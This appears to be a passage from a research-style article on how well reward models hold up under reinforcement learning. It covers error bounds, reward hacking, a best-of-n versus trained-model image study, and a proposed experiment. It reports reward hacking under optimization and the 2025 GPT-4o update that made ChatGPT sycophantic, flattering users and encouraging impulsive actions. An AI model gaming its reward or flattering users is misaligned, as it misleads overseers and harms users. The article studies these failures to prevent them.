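Ordinary accuracy counts every misranked pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows which errors affect reinforcement learning. If a response scores below the policy's current average, training generally makes it rarer, so it usually doesn't matter whether its score is slightly too low or much too low. Errors on responses the policy almost never writes also have little effect at first.

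Some evaluator errors help training. Suppose the policy often writes mediocre responses and rarely writes excellent ones. If the scores are accurate, the mediocre responses score above average, so training makes them more common, and the policy can get stuck on them for a very long time. An evaluator that wrongly gives them low scores prevents this. Shang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small model to satisfy two constraints at once, one of which it already met far more often. When each constraint earned half the reward, the model could learn only the easier one, whereas rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both.

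From this they built a harm-aware accuracy. It counts a test item as correct if

highest score among the worse responses < the larger of (score of the better response, policy's average score)

so it forgives a misranking when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. They then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models each and measured the gain in gold score. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 0.8, so the experiment cannot say precisely how weak the prediction is. It does make a strong one unlikely, since the result was similar across several settings.

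Rare errors that make no difference in a short training run may also determine the outcome of a longer one. The proof limits how probable a set of misjudged responses can be at the start of training if it is to remain harmless, and this limit shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the simplest case, each extra unit of training time divides the limit by about 22,000.

### What a low average error can hide

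In the worst case, a good test result guarantees very little. Suppose that scores and true quality both lie between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator's average error on the starting policy's outputs is e. If an optimizer makes no output more than c times as likely as before, the average error on the optimized outputs is at most

c × e

For best-of-n, c equals n, so an average error of 0.01 guarantees an error of at most 0.16 under best-of-16. With 100 or more draws, the bound is at least 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

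Reinforcement learning has no such cap. A completely misjudged output as rare as the flaw in the earlier worked example adds only 0.00001 to the average error, but a policy that learns to produce only that output has an average error of 1. To rule this out by testing, developers would need to show that the average error is below 0.00001. If the output is a long text whose exact wording has a probability of one in 10⁵⁰, the threshold falls to 10⁻⁵⁰, and no feasible test is that precise. To guarantee that an evaluator stays accurate under a strong optimizer, developers therefore need to limit the optimizer, test the evaluator on the outputs the optimizer will reach, or make some assumption about how errors are distributed.

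Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of this problem. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leaves true reward lower than at the start. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. In all four of their realistic settings, the proxy correlated with true reward at the start, but the correlation broke down under reinforcement learning. They also cite an earlier proof that a proxy is safe under every possible optimization only if it is the true reward in different units.

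Developers can plan for the worst case instead of testing for it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) trains a policy to maximize performance under the least favourable reward that has a given correlation with the true one. In several environments, this gave better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) derives an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline in true reward. Real evaluators have mostly done better than the worst case, but the theory explains why a test under a weak optimizer can't guarantee that they will.

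### Sixteen images against one from a trained model

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the two optimizers on image generation. It tested a public version of the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained by reinforcement learning on an automatic reward, which uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. On 398 new prompts, it measured how many images from the original model it takes to match one from the trained model.

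With a perfect evaluator choosing among the images, best-of-n needed 7.5 images to match one image from the trained model. With a practical evaluator, a vision-language model asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, even 32 were not enough. A set of 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of prompts, but the evaluator chose a correct one for only 58.8%, compared with 68.0% for a single image from the trained model. In this case, the evaluator limited best-of-n more than the image model did.

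The reward used in training was also poor at selecting images. On the 258 prompts with objects it could recognize, its picks from 16 images were correct 43.2% of the time, compared with 46.0% for the vision-language model's picks. Yet a single image from the model trained on that reward was correct 54.6% of the time. Judging the reward by best-of-16 would therefore have underestimated what reinforcement learning could do with it. One reason may be that training can combine weak signals from many prompts, while best-of-n has to rely on the signal from each prompt alone. The experiment did not train an image model on the vision-language model's scores, so it doesn't show which would have been the better reward.

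Best-of-n also tests an evaluator only on images the original model can produce. When prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for 52% of prompts. A single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. A test with 16 draws therefore gives almost no information about how an evaluator scores images that only the trained model makes.

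The choice of judge nearly reversed the comparison. The table gives the share of correct images in one set of 796. Half were picked by the vision-language model from 16 candidates each, and half came from the trained model.

| Judged by | Best-of-16 | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| A detector, like the training reward | 59.5% | 70.4% |
| A second vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% |

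The detector was better at recognizing correct images from the trained model than correct ones from the original. The second vision-language model accepted 35% of the wrong images that the first had picked, but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images. The first model, which is similar to the second, had ranked each wrong pick above 15 other images, so these picks tended to be wrong in ways that such models miss. An evaluator's accuracy on random outputs can therefore overstate its accuracy on outputs selected from as few as 16.

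### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

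OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly.

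OpenAI's finished model did well in offline evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model because the other results were good. It later called the launch the wrong decision. It now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the measurements look good, and gives more weight to testers who simply talk to the model.

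OpenAI tested the final policy after all its training, so weak search was not the main problem here. The main problem was that the trial, like the new reward, largely measured whether users liked the answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that experiments with a gold evaluator leave out this gap between labels and what people really want. Running the strong optimizer before judging an evaluator is therefore not enough if the final measurement shares the evaluator's errors. We also can't tell from this case which part of the reward did the damage, because OpenAI changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

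### An experiment that could settle the question

Present evidence suggests that low-compute tests are good at rejecting bad evaluators but poor at ranking decent ones for reinforcement learning. There is less evidence about how quality declines after its peak. Malik and colleagues kept only the best checkpoints, and Razin and colleagues and Shang and colleagues mainly measured how fast the gold score rises. A low-compute test might predict how high quality will go, which a developer who stops early needs to know, without predicting when it will fall, which a developer planning a long run needs to know.

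A decisive experiment would need about 30 evaluators to distinguish reliably between a true correlation of 0.7 and one of 0.3. All of them should be good enough that a sensible team might use them, because deliberately bad ones would inflate every correlation. They should differ in size, base model and training data, and include ensembles, evaluators retrained on a policy's outputs, evaluators trained against attacks, and judges that reason.

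Before the full training runs, the researchers would record each evaluator's results on the tests that need little compute: accuracy on ordinary pairs, accuracy on pairs of very good responses, the spread of its scores on each policy's outputs, and best-of-n at 16 and at 1,000 draws. They would also include a short reinforcement learning run, since it may turn out to be the best compromise. They would publish their predictions before starting the full runs.

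They would then train at least three different policies against every evaluator, with several random seeds, and continue well past the point where quality peaks. Three policies and three seeds would make 270 runs, which is feasible with small models. For each run they would record the highest quality reached, the point at which it was reached and how far quality later fell. They would have to measure quality using a source that shares as little as possible with the evaluators. Some tasks have answers that can be checked. For the others, people would read samples from late in training, comparing them in pairs and also looking for habits across many responses. They could also use each evaluator as the gold standard for the others, as Wen and colleagues did. This would add many more comparisons with little extra work, but it should only be a supplement, because related models share errors.

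If the weak-optimizer tests correctly ranked the evaluators on all three outcomes for a policy not used to choose the tests, there would be little reason to run strong optimization during evaluation. If they predicted the peak in quality but not the fall after it, they would be enough for teams that can measure quality often enough to stop optimizing in time. If only the short training run predicted anything, every new policy would need its own tests. If quality fell least under the evaluators that had faced strong optimizers in training, even though they looked no better beforehand, that would be the best evidence yet for training evaluators that way.
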